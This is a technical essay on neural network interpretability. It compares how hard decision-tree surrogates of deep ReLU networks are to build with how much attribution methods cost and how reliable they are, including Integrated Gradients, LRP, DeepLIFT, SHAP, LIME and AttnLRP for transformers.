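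Before the deletions, a network with N hidden units gives a tree with 2ᴺ leaves, however the units are arranged. The ten-layer tent network and a one-layer network with 20 units both start with 1,048,576 leaves. The arrangement affects only how many leaves remain after the deletions, which is 1,024 for the tent network on inputs between 0 and 1 and at most 21 for the single layer. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) gives an example of an intractable tree that doesn't involve depth, in which a first layer with 64 filters already produces 2⁶⁴ branches, or about 18 billion billion.

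On a very small network the exact tree can be excellent. Aytekin trained a network with two hidden layers of two units each to compute y = x² for inputs between −2.5 and 2.5. Its tree had 16 leaves, and five remained after he removed the redundant ones:

| When x is | The network computes |
|---|---|
| below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00x − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 |
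| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
| above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 |

Aytekin points out that the network has not learned that x² is symmetrical. The table also shows that the network outputs negative values for x² when the input is between about −0.12 and 0.21. A reader can find both faults in the table's five lines, and they hold for every input in the stated ranges, including untested ones.

Little of this carries over to larger networks. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) extends the conversion to convolutional and recurrent networks and introduces RENTT, an algorithm that does it with less time and memory. Monke and colleagues still expect trouble with images and other complex data. Their formula for the number of nodes contains one factor per unit, so layers count only through the units they add, although they describe the growth as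 exponential in both units and layers. Even a single path through such a tree would be unreadable. In a network with 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 64 units, each split has 784 coefficients and the full path to a leaf has 192 splits, which makes about 150,000 numbers. Monke and colleagues accept that their trees may be too complex to understand, so they use these exact surrogates to calculate feature importance scores, which are a form of attribution.

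### How many regions do real networks have?

The tent network depends on precisely chosen weights. Each layer doubles the number of pieces because the previous layer's output sweeps from 0 to 1 and back. If the peaks fall short of 1, later layers add fewer pieces. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a similar sawtooth network, which they credit to Telgarsky, and most of the pieces disappeared.

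Montúfar and colleagues had anticipated the worry that their region counts might hold only for isolated, perfect settings of the weights. They replied that every region has some volume, so a small enough change to the weights preserves all the regions, and randomly chosen weights have a nonzero, though possibly very small, chance of producing just as many. The two positions are compatible, and premise 1 depends on which networks training produces.

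Hanin and Rolnick proved that, in a network with random initial weights, the average number of regions along a line through the input space is proportional to the number of units. A unit creates a new boundary only where its weighted sum crosses its threshold. To create many boundaries, the sum would have to cross the threshold many times, which requires either very steep responses or careful coordination between layers. Random weights rarely meet either condition, and Hanin and Rolnick think training has difficulty reaching them too. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST to between 95% and 98% test accuracy and counted the regions along lines through training images. The count started very close to the number of units, dipped early in training, recovered, and never moved far from its starting value. By this rule, a typical 20-unit network would have about 20 regions along a line,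 compared with 1,024 for the tent network.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, extended the result from lines to whole input spaces. They counted activation regions, meaning sets of inputs that switch on the same units, of which there are always at least as many as linear regions. For a network with N units and n inputs, where N is at least n, the average number per unit of volume is at most

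(T × N)ⁿ / n!

The number of layers does not appear. It can enter indirectly through T, which depends on how steeply the units respond to the inputs, but in their analysis T stays under control at the start of training unless the network is deep and narrow. (The tent network, with ten layers of two units, is about as narrow as a network can be.)

They also tried to increase the number of regions by training a network with three hidden layers of 32 units on random points in the plane with random yes-or-no labels. This task has no pattern to learn, and more regions would help the network memorise the points. The theory predicts about 96²/2 = 4,608 regions for this network before training. The number rose during training, but only by a small constant factor. A network with a single hidden layer of 96 units can have up to 4,657 regions in the plane, so stacking the units in three layers gained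 very little.

These results leave some room for premise 1. They cover averages, and Hanin and Rolnick suspect that depth may affect how much the number of regions varies between networks. They believe that convolutional networks and residual networks (whose layers add to their input instead of replacing it) behave the same way, but had not verified the details. When a network has fewer units than inputs, as in many of their MNIST networks, the bound on the total rises to 2^N, which permits a vast number of regions at any depth. Montúfar and colleagues also found a small counterexample. They trained one network with a single layer of 20 units and another with two layers of ten on the same two-class problem. The two-layer network followed the boundary between the classes more accurately, using more linear pieces.

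The number of regions is also an imperfect guide to the size of a surrogate. If we label the tent network's output "yes" only when it is above 2, the answer is always "no", and a one-leaf tree matches it perfectly across all 1,024 regions. The number of regions can also understate the size of the surrogate. The XOR network has only two regions on the unit square, but its boundaries are diagonal, and Nguyen and colleagues note that a tree that splits on one feature at a time would in theory need infinitely many rules to match a slanted boundary.

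Ren, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting and Disentangling Feature Components of Various Complexity from DNNs*, measure complexity by imitation rather than by counting regions. They train a series of networks, each deeper than the last, to reproduce the values that a trained network computes at one of its layers. They define values as simple if a network with few layers can reproduce them, however many layers the original used. They conclude that the complexity of what a network has learned is usually far below the maximum its architecture allows, and that simple tasks mostly lead to simple features. Their extreme example is a deep network trained on linear regression, a problem whose answer is a single weighted sum. Their estimates err on the high side, because an imitating network can fail to learn values that its depth would allow it to compute. For premise 1, this means that a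 deep network's function may be as simple as the task it was trained for.

### The same function in different languages

Each size given so far assumes a particular kind of surrogate, and that choice can greatly affect the size. One example is eight-input parity, for which DeepRED needed 128 rules. A tree that tests one input per split needs 256 leaves, because flipping any input changes the parity, so every path must test all eight.

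Kumano and Akutsu (2022), in *Comparison of the Representational Power of Random Forests, Binary Decision Diagrams*, point out that a binary decision diagram, which is a decision tree whose branches can merge again, handles parity far more efficiently. After the first three inputs, all that matters is whether the number on so far is odd or even, so the tree's eight branches merge into two. The diagram has one node for the first input and two for each of the other seven, or 15 in total, plus the two final answers. A tree that can split on the sum of the inputs is also short, since it only has to find which of nine possible values the sum has.

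| Language | Size with 8 inputs | Size with 16 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| IF-THEN rules for "odd" | 128 rules, 1,024 conditions | 32,768 rules, 524,288 conditions |
| Tree, one input per split | 256 leaves | 65,536 leaves |
| Binary decision diagram | 15 nodes | 31 nodes |
| Tree that can split on the sum | 9 leaves | 17 leaves |

Depth has nothing to do with these numbers. Zilke and colleagues built their parity network with five hidden layers, but one hidden layer of eight units can do the same job. With s as the number of inputs that are on, the output is

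ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1) + 2·ReLU(s − 2) − … − 2·ReLU(s − 7),

which is 1 when s is odd and 0 when it is even. (The first two terms are the XOR network.) This shallow network needs a 256-leaf tree just as the deep one does.

The tent network also has a simpler description if x is written in binary (0.3 becomes 0.01001…). If the first digit after the point is 0, the tent map doubles x, which deletes that digit and moves the others up one place. If the first digit is 1, the map also deletes it and moves the others up, but then flips them all. After ten tents, the output is above ½ exactly when the tenth and eleventh binary digits of x differ. This is the XOR of two digits, so a tree that can split on digits copies the network with the four leaves from the first section, compared with 1,025 for a tree that splits on x.

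This is consistent with Telgarsky's theorem, which covers trees that split on the features or on weighted sums of them, not on binary digits. But it limits what the theorem implies for surrogates in general, because a function that is hard to represent with such trees may still have a short description in other terms. Finding those terms is a separate problem. We picked out the tenth and eleventh digits because we knew how the network was built, and nothing would lead an extraction algorithm that started from x alone to try them.

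In the opposite direction, Kumano and Akutsu also prove that any decision tree or random forest (a set of trees that vote) can be rewritten as a network with two hidden layers and a number of units proportional to the number of nodes. So if no small network with two hidden layers computes the same function as a deep network, any tree or forest that matches the deep network exactly must be large. But a function can require large trees and forests even when depth isn't essential, as parity shows. Networks can be much more compact than trees without being deep. Jaakkola and Lee show in *Locally Constant Networks* that M units are enough to encode a tree with 2^M leaves, if its splits can combine several features.

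No neutral scale exists for comparing a diagram with 15 nodes to a tree with nine leaves. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues argue that the field still lacks a principled notion of interpretability for comparing different kinds of model. A claim that a network is too complex to simplify is therefore incomplete unless it states which representation was tried, such as a diagram or a tree.

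### Do later layers need more complicated rules?

*Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2020) measured how hard it is to write rules for each layer of a network separately. It used M-of-N rules, which TREPAN also uses in its splits, because these rules resemble the way a unit adds up evidence and compares it with a threshold.

For each unit, they first chose a threshold that divides "on" from "off", then did the same for each of its inputs. They sorted the inputs by the size of their weights and tried every rule of the form "at least M of the first N". This reduces an exponential search to about n² rules for a unit with n inputs. Each candidate received a score:

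error + β × complexity

The error is the share of examples on which the rule and the unit disagree. The complexity is the length of the rule after translation into plain IF-THEN rules, on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1. Raising β favours shorter rules, so repeating the search with different values of β shows how much accuracy is lost with each simplification. Translation can make a rule much longer. For one unit in the first layer of an image network, the most accurate rule had the form 5-of-13. A person can read it as one sentence with 13 conditions, but it translates into 1,287 plain rules with five conditions each.

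Odense and d'Avila Garcez described each layer using the network's real values as inputs to that layer, so mistakes from earlier layers could not accumulate. The trade-off between accuracy and complexity did not become steadily worse from one layer to the next, as it should have if later layers were harder to simplify in themselves. Their main MNIST network had two convolutional layers, a layer of 128 units, and an output layer. The 128-unit layer was the hardest to describe, with no accurate rules at any level of complexity, and the output layer was the easiest. Rules for the output layer agreed with the network 98.7% of the time at a complexity of only 0.06, though a rule that always answered "no" for a given digit would already be right about 90% of the time. On a small network for evaluating cars, rules for the first hidden layer reached 90.3% accuracy at a complexity of 0.131, while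 simpler rules for the second, at 0.057, reached 98.4%.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez attribute the trouble in the 128-unit layer mainly to the number of inputs to each unit. Many of these inputs have too little effect individually to be included in a rule, but together they change the result. The type of unit also mattered. Without any change in depth, replacing ReLU in the first two layers with tanh, a smooth function that levels off at both ends, allowed much simpler rules in the first three layers for about the same error.

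The search is approximate and may have missed better rules, although the improvement was slight on the small networks where Odense and d'Avila Garcez could run CORELS, a slower method that finds optimal rules. A bigger limitation is that the rules for the output layer refer to hidden units, not pixels, so a reader learns little from them without knowing what those units respond to. Describing the whole network in terms of its inputs would still require rules for the middle layer, which is hard to simplify. Odense and d'Avila Garcez doubt that this is possible in general, and suggest using rules for the output layer and importance scores for the hidden units in those rules.

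### The version of the premise that survives

Adding a layer does not always make a network harder to simplify, so the strong reading of premise 1 is false. A layer that only copies its input leaves the network's function unchanged, and parity is equally hard for trees to represent whether the network computing it has one hidden layer or five. A weaker reading is provably true, since depth lets a small network compute functions that no tree of reasonable size can approximate. But networks seem to get close to being this hard to approximate only when someone sets their weights deliberately, and even then there may be a short description in a language other than trees.

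For trained networks, the best-supported version of the claim is that more units, rather than more layers, make a network harder to simplify. People usually deepen a network by adding layers of the same width, which also adds units. Adding a fourth layer of 32 units to the 96-unit network that memorised points in the plane raises Hanin and Rolnick's estimate from 4,608 regions to 8,192, but the estimate would be the same if all 128 units were in a single layer. Someone who compared only the three-layer and four-layer networks could easily attribute the added complexity to depth.

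## How do attribution methods assign credit through many layers?

One premise of the case for attribution is that extra hidden layers do not make attributions harder to obtain. This is correct for computing time, though it may not hold for the accuracy of the scores. Some attribution methods work backwards through the network and need one more simple step for each extra layer. Others change the input, rerun the network and compare the outputs, without handling layers individually.

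### Why an extra layer costs so little

The backward methods build on backpropagation, the procedure that training uses to calculate gradients. A gradient is a list of slopes, one per input feature, and each slope is the rate at which the output changes as that feature changes. By the chain rule, the slope of a chain of functions is the product of their slopes, so each added function requires one more multiplication. In the tent network from the previous section, three layers turn an input of x = 0.3 into 0.6, then 0.8, then 0.4. The tent map has slope 2 below ½ and −2 above it, so the three slopes are 2, −2 and −2, and the slope of the whole network at 0.3 is their product, 8.

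Wider layers create many routes from an input to the output. With three hidden layers of 32 units there are 32,768 routes from each input, and a fourth layer raises that to over a million. DeepRED ran out of memory because of this kind of growth. Backpropagation avoids it by adding up, at each unit, the contributions of all routes from that unit to the output before it moves down a layer. This works because the contributions are numbers. DeepRED can't do the same because two different rules for the same condition don't add up to one rule. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, describe relevance propagation, one of the methods below, in terms of routes. They score every route through the network, define a unit's score as the sum over the routes that pass through it, and calculate that sum without listing the routes.

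Doubling the number of layers at the same width therefore roughly doubles the time for one pass through the network. For the backward methods and the methods that only rerun the network, depth increases running time only by making each pass longer.

This advantage over surrogates is smaller than premise 2 suggests. Attribution handles depth better than DeepRED does, but not better than surrogate methods in general, because extra layers slow TREPAN and ECLAIRE in much the same way as they slow attribution.

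### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

The gradient for feature i, ∂f/∂xᵢ, measures how the output would respond to a small change in that feature. The gradient itself needs no baseline. To turn gradients into contributions, people often multiply each one by the feature's value, which amounts to using an input of all zeros as the baseline. For a linear model such as f = 3x₁ + 2x₂, this gives exactly what each term adds to the output.

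The XOR network's output is h1 − 2·h2. At (1,0), h1 equals x1 + x2 and h2 is exactly at its threshold. Software usually sets the slope of a ReLU to 0 there, which makes the gradient (1, 1). Multiplying the gradient by the input gives scores of 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. The gradient alone is misleading here because raising either feature would activate h2 and lower the output.

Gradients also fail where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although x is the only reason that the output is 1 and not 0. Their method, Integrated Gradients, takes the average slope along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

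IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average slope is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. Integrated Gradients measures how much each feature contributed to the change in output between the baseline and the input. For the XOR network, h2 stays off along the line from (0,0) to (1,0), so both slopes are 1 throughout. Multiplying them by the changes in the two features, 1 and 0, gives scores of 1 and 0.

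In practice, the computer averages the gradient over a finite number of points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually get within 5% of the true value, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation network. They recommend a baseline that contains no signal and has an output near 0, such as a black image. With a black baseline, a pixel that is already black scores 0 even if the network relies on it being dark, because the formula multiplies by xᵢ − xᵢ′. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) warn that using an all-zero baseline confuses importance to the model with being nonzero.

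### Relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and divides it among the units in the last hidden layer, then divides each unit's share among the units below, and so on down to the features. If unit j has relevance Rⱼ, then input i to that layer receives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ, where zᵢⱼ = xᵢ × wᵢⱼ

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection from unit i to unit j, so zᵢⱼ is the amount that i adds to j's weighted sum. The widely used ε-rule adds a small number to the denominator to avoid dividing by a number close to zero. The scores describe how much of the output came through each unit and feature. The user doesn't choose a baseline, although the basic rule in effect measures every contribution relative to zero.

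At (1,0) the XOR network has h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, so h1 gets all the credit for the output of 1. The weighted sum of h1 is 1 + 0, so x1 gets 1 and x2 gets 0. The deeper version of the network, with a second hidden layer that copies the first, adds one step, which passes the 1 and the 0 back unchanged.

Deep Taylor decomposition provides a mathematical reason for dividing relevance this way. It replaces each unit by a linear approximation around some reference point, and so approximates the network one unit at a time instead of all at once. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, write the output of unit j as

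fⱼ(x) = Σᵢ Jⱼᵢ xᵢ + bⱼ

where Jⱼᵢ is the unit's slope with respect to input i, and bⱼ collects everything constant, including the error of the approximation. Multiplying both sides by Rⱼ/fⱼ(x) turns the left side into the unit's relevance and the right side into shares. Input i receives Jⱼᵢ xᵢ Rⱼ/fⱼ(x), and the constant term absorbs the rest. Different reference points produce different rules, and a good rule leaves little relevance in the constant.

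DeepLIFT runs the network on both the input and a baseline, and passes back differences instead of values. Its scores explain why the output differs from the baseline's output, as those of Integrated Gradients do, but it gets there in a single backward pass. It replaces each slope by a multiplier, which for a ReLU is normally the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its weighted sum. Multipliers combine across layers as slopes do:

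m(x, y) = Σₕ m(x, h) × m(h, y)

The contribution of x is then its change from the baseline times m(x, y). In the flat example above, the weighted sum 1 − x goes from 1 to −1 and the ReLU's output goes from 1 to 0, so the multiplier is ½ and x gets a score of 1, whereas the gradient gave 0. In the XOR network, moving from (0,0) to (1,0) raises h1 by 1 and leaves h2 at 0, so the scores are again 1 and 0.

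### Shapley values, SHAP and LIME

Shapley values come from a 1953 result in game theory about dividing a joint payoff among players. Applied to a network, they measure how much a feature changes the output when it joins the features already present, averaged over every order in which the features could join. With n features, and v(S) as the output when only the features in the set S are present, the score is

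φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i, and the first bracket is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. For the XOR network at (1,0), we set absent features to their values in the baseline (0,0). Adding x1 raises the output from 0 to 1 whether it is added first or second. Adding x2 changes nothing, because it is 0 in both the input and the baseline. The Shapley values are therefore 1 for x1 and 0 for x2.

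*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), by Lundberg and Lee, brought Shapley values into wide use under the name SHAP. It treats an attribution as a small model of its own,

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

where zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods fit this form, and that only Shapley values satisfy three further conditions, one of which is that the scores add up to the prediction. The starting value φ₀ is usually the average prediction, as *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) sets it out.

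LIME also fits a small model g, but looks for the one that best imitates the network near the input. It minimises

Σ_z π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

over a sample of variations z on the input. The weight π(z) is larger for variations closer to the original, and Ω(g) penalises complicated models. KernelSHAP, a popular way to estimate Shapley values, solves the same problem without the penalty. It gives a variation in which k of the n features are present the weight

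(n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of n. The weight is infinite when all or none of the features are present, so the fit must be exact there. Lundberg and Lee proved that, if the regression uses every possible subset, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. The best-known attribution method is therefore also a local linear surrogate, with its weights chosen to satisfy Shapley's conditions.

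LIME's result depends on how it varies the input, although it has no single baseline. If it varies (1,0) by switching features to their values in (0,0), the output always equals x1, and an unpenalised linear fit has coefficients of 1 and 0. If it instead adds small random amounts to both features, as likely to be positive as negative, both coefficients are 0, because the XOR network's output peaks where x1 + x2 = 1 and falls equally on both sides, which makes the best linear fit flat.

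### How much the baseline decides

With (0,0) as the baseline, Integrated Gradients, relevance propagation, DeepLIFT and Shapley values all assign 1 to x1 and 0 to x2. This agreement is weak evidence that the methods are right, because only x1 differs from the baseline. Any method that scores unchanged features 0 and distributes the whole change in output must produce these scores. When two features change, the methods can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function min(x1, x2), with input (1,3) and baseline (0,0). Integrated Gradients gives scores of 1 and 0, because x1 is the smaller of the two all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values are ½ each, because neither feature raises the output without the other.

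Changing the baseline can alter the scores just as much. These are the Shapley values for the same XOR network and the same input, (1,0):

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Score for x1 | Score for x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1,1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average over all four 0/1 inputs | ½ | ¼ | ¼ |

Compared with (1,1), the output is 1 because x2 is off. In the last row, v(S) is the average output over all values of the absent features. Knowing only one feature of an XOR doesn't change the expected output, so whichever feature is added first contributes 0 and the other contributes ½. Each feature is added second in half of the orderings, so each gets a credit of ¼.

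All three rows are correct because each compares the input with a different baseline. Sarpong and Commey argue on similar grounds that attributions mean little unless a study reports its baseline. They also note that researchers have distinguished at least four kinds of "Shapley value" for explaining models. When features are correlated, for example, the result depends on whether the values substituted for an absent feature take account of the features still present. If they don't, the method tests the network on combinations that never occur, as TREPAN does when it draws each feature separately.

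### Completeness and implementation invariance

An attribution is complete if its scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the network's output for the input and its output for the baseline. The size of a score then has a meaning, because a score of 0.3 accounts for 0.3 units of that difference. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) defines a method as implementation invariant if it gives the same attributions to any two networks that produce the same output for every input, even if the networks are built differently.

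| Method | Complete? | Implementation-invariant? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | no | yes |
| Integrated Gradients | yes | yes |
| Relevance propagation | adds up to f(x), apart from what constants absorb | not in general |
| DeepLIFT | yes | not in general |
| Shapley values | yes | yes |
| LIME | not guaranteed | yes |

Sundararajan and colleagues show how the backward methods can break invariance with two small networks:

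- A = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))
- B = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

Networks A and B compute the same function, because their inner sums differ only when x1 is below 1, where both networks output 0. At the input (3,1), both output 1. With (0,0) as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives the features scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in both networks. DeepLIFT gives the same scores for A, but 2 and −1 for B. In A, the constant −1 is added at the last unit, and DeepLIFT accounts for it by halving both scores. In B, the constant is added at a unit that receives only x1, so only x1's score falls.

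Relevance propagation produces the same two pairs of scores if constants receive no relevance. If constants receive their share, the features score 3 and −1 and the constant scores −1 in both networks. The scores are then invariant, but the two features' scores add up to 2, while the output is 1. This example fits Sarpong and Commey's summary, which marks invariance as conditional for both methods.

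Sundararajan and colleagues also require sensitivity, which means that if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score. Completeness guarantees sensitivity, but gradients violate it, as the flat example showed. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues report that most attribution methods for multi-layer networks violate two basic conditions, which match sensitivity and implementation invariance.

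### What each method costs

The number of passes through the network depends on the method and often on the number of features, but never on the number of layers. For an MNIST image, with its 784 pixels, the requirements are roughly as follows:

| Method | Passes needed | For 784 features |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, relevance propagation | 1 forward, 1 backward | 2 |
| DeepLIFT | the same, plus 1 forward on the baseline | 3 |
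| Integrated Gradients, 20 to 300 points | 1 forward and 1 backward per point | 40 to 600 |
| Shapley values, one sampled ordering | about 1 forward per feature | about 784 |
| Shapley values, exact | 2ⁿ forward | about 10²³⁶ |
| LIME, KernelSHAP | 1 forward per variation | as many as the user samples |

Exact Shapley values are generally impractical to compute above about 20 features, by Sarpong and Commey's estimate, since 20 features already require over a million runs. Sampling random orderings gives an estimate that is right on average, with variance inversely proportional to the number of orderings. A hundred orderings of 784 pixels take about 78,000 runs. The most demanding methods therefore need far more runs than the least demanding, and the gap comes entirely from the number of features, so a shallow network with 784 inputs has the same problem as a deep one.

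Trees are an exception. TreeSHAP calculates exact Shapley values for a set of T trees, each with at most L leaves and depth D, in time proportional to T × L × D². Someone with a faithful tree surrogate can therefore calculate exact attributions for it, even when doing so for the network would take too much computation.

### Adapting the methods to transformers

Transformers, the networks behind today's large language models, process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Their attention layers calculate how much weight each token should give to the others, then use these weights to mix the tokens' values. Gradients, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and LIME apply to transformers without new formulas, because backpropagation and rerunning the network work as before. Relevance propagation has to be adapted, because its basic formula divides up a sum with fixed weights, while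 an attention layer calculates its weights from the input. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) identifies two kinds of layer that need new rules: those that multiply two calculated quantities, and those that normalise values to a standard scale.

Achtibat and colleagues derived rules for both, and for the softmax function, which turns raw attention scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

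- **Products.** When the network multiplies an attention weight by a value, each of the two receives half of the relevance.
- **Softmax.** If Aᵢ is the weight that softmax calculates from the raw score Zᵢ, and Rᵢ is the relevance of that weight, the raw score receives Zᵢ × (Rᵢ − Aᵢ × Σₖ Rₖ).
- **Normalisation.** Relevance passes through unchanged. A linear approximation at the input itself would leave about 99% of it in the constant term.

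These steps are all local, so the method, called AttnLRP, still needs only one backward pass. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses a simple version for forecasting models, multiplying the input by a gradient that ordinary software calculates with slightly altered slopes at the non-linear, attention and normalisation layers. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses the AttnLRP rules to score tokens in models that handle both images and text. With such methods, somebody still has to work out where each rule belongs in a new architecture. DynamicLRP, the algorithm in *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025), avoids much of this work by attaching rules to the elementary operations that software already records for backpropagation. Each operation passes relevance on once it has received all the relevance due to it from later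 operations.

*Layer-wise Relevance Propagation eXplains Transformers*, the documentation for the AttnLRP software LXT, describes the amount of computation as constant in the number of layers. Only the number of passes can be constant, because every pass goes through every layer. Achtibat and colleagues count two forward passes and one backward pass when the software saves memory by recalculating some values. A perturbation method that tests one token at a time needs a forward pass for every token in the text. Achtibat and colleagues left KernelSHAP out of their tests on large language models because it required too much computation.

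To compare the accuracy of attribution methods, the AttnLRP paper removed tokens once from most to least relevant and once in the opposite order, then measured the area between the two resulting curves of model confidence. A larger area means that the scores better separate important tokens from unimportant ones. For next-word prediction on Wikipedia with the language model LLaMA 2-7b, AttnLRP scored 10.93, Integrated Gradients 4.05 and gradient × input 0.18, while random scores were near 0. CP-LRP, an earlier adaptation by Ali and colleagues that treats attention weights as constants and sends relevance only through the values, scored 7.85.

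*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the rule for products breaks implementation invariance. If a network calculates 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 as (2 × 3) × 4, the rule assigns 12 to the 4 and 12 to the product 2 × 3, so the final scores for 2, 3 and 4 are 6, 6 and 12. If the network calculates 2 × (3 × 4), the scores are 12, 6 and 6. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros gives each number 8 in both cases. The paper also reports a test on a small attention network without softmax, trained on MNIST and run with the multiplications grouped in two ways. The outputs were identical, but the two sets of AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79.

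They also compared several methods with leave-one-out scores, which record how much the output changes when one token is missing. On film-review sentences classified by the language model BERT, the average correlation with leave-one-out was 0.52 for CP-LRP, 0.22 for AttnLRP and −0.05 for Integrated Gradients. Achtibat and colleagues' test ranked the two LRP variants the other way round. On longer reviews the two variants were almost level, at 0.26 and 0.25. Leave-one-out is an imperfect standard. In the multiplication example, it gives each of the three numbers a score of 24, so the scores add up to 72 for an output of 24. When You and colleagues removed tokens in order of relevance, AttnLRP did slightly better on the short sentences and CP-LRP on the long reviews. Both variants take only a single backward pass, and which one assigns credit more accurately depends on the test.

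## Do attributions stay cheap and reliable as networks get deeper?

Extra layers add little to the computation an attribution requires, but they can make it less reliable. In deep networks without skip connections, the gradients at neighbouring inputs can be almost unrelated, and several popular relevance rules gradually lose the information from the later layers. Other methods avoid both problems. But none of the usual scores guarantees that the top-scoring features are enough to determine the output, and obtaining such a guarantee can take a lot of computation even for shallow networks.

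### Gradients that turn into noise

A gradient is more useful as an explanation if it also holds for nearby inputs. In the ten-layer tent network, the slope is −1,024 at x = 0.3 and +1,024 at x = 0.301. Both values are correct, but neither holds for inputs 0.001 away.

The tent network has carefully chosen weights, but random weights can have a similar effect. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues built ReLU networks with one input, 200 units per hidden layer and random weights, and calculated the slope at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the slope drifted like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar slopes. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

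They also proved that the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs is 1/2ᴸ, where L is the number of layers. "Typical" means that in every layer, each input activates half of the units and a quarter are active for both. A gradient is a sum over all the routes through active units, and with random weights the routes are uncorrelated. The correlation is therefore the number of routes active for both inputs, divided by the number active for one. At each layer, a quarter of the possible routes stay active for both inputs and half stay active for one, so the ratio halves. After ten layers it is about 0.001, and after 24 it is about 0.00000006.

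Depth itself matters here, not just the number of units. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that the slope of a network with one hidden layer gets closer to a random walk as the layer widens, so widening alone never turns the slope into white noise. For surrogates, the evidence pointed to the number of units instead.

Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow the correlation's decay to (¾)ᴸ, but this still leaves it below 0.06 after ten layers. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales the values in each layer to a standard range, helps more, and the correlation then falls only in proportion to 1/√L. For a network with 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if each layer's own contribution is scaled down to a tenth.

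Their theorems apply to networks before training, and they expected training to reduce the problem. They were also trying to explain why deep networks are hard to train, not why heatmaps are noisy. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) provides more recent evidence from a trained network, comparing attribution methods on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with skip connections. It measures, among other things, how much a heatmap changes when the image changes slightly. The plain gradient scored 1.29, the worst result in the main comparison. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of 50 noisy copies of the image, scored 0.60 but took 1.12 seconds per image instead of 0.02. AttnLRP scored 0.46 in 0.10 seconds. Steadier attributions are therefore available for a modest increase in computing time, though results from a single network can't show how much of the instability is due to depth.

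### Relevance rules that forget the later layers

The basic relevance formula lets a unit's contribution be positive or negative. Some popular variants, including the rule that deep Taylor decomposition uses after a ReLU layer, pass back only the positive contributions. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) showed that these variants become less and less sensitive to the later layers as relevance travels down the network.

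For example, suppose every layer has two units, and each unit passes 70% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 30% to the other unit in that layer. We start with all the relevance on the top layer's left unit to explain class A, and on its right unit to explain class B.

| Layers passed | Class A (left, right) | Class B (left, right) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.7 |
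| 2 | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.42, 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.505, 0.495 | 0.495, 0.505 |
| 10 | 0.50005, 0.49995 | 0.49995, 0.50005 |

After ten layers, the two classes have almost the same explanation. Each layer mixes the two units' relevance, and later layers can't undo the mixing without negative numbers. Sixt and colleagues proved more generally that, under mild conditions, a long product of matrices with no negative entries approaches a matrix of rank 1. Such a matrix turns every starting vector into the same pattern, differing only in scale, and normalising the heatmap removes that difference. If each unit in the example instead passed on shares of 1.2 and −0.2, the total would still be 1, but the two classes' explanations would move further apart with every layer.

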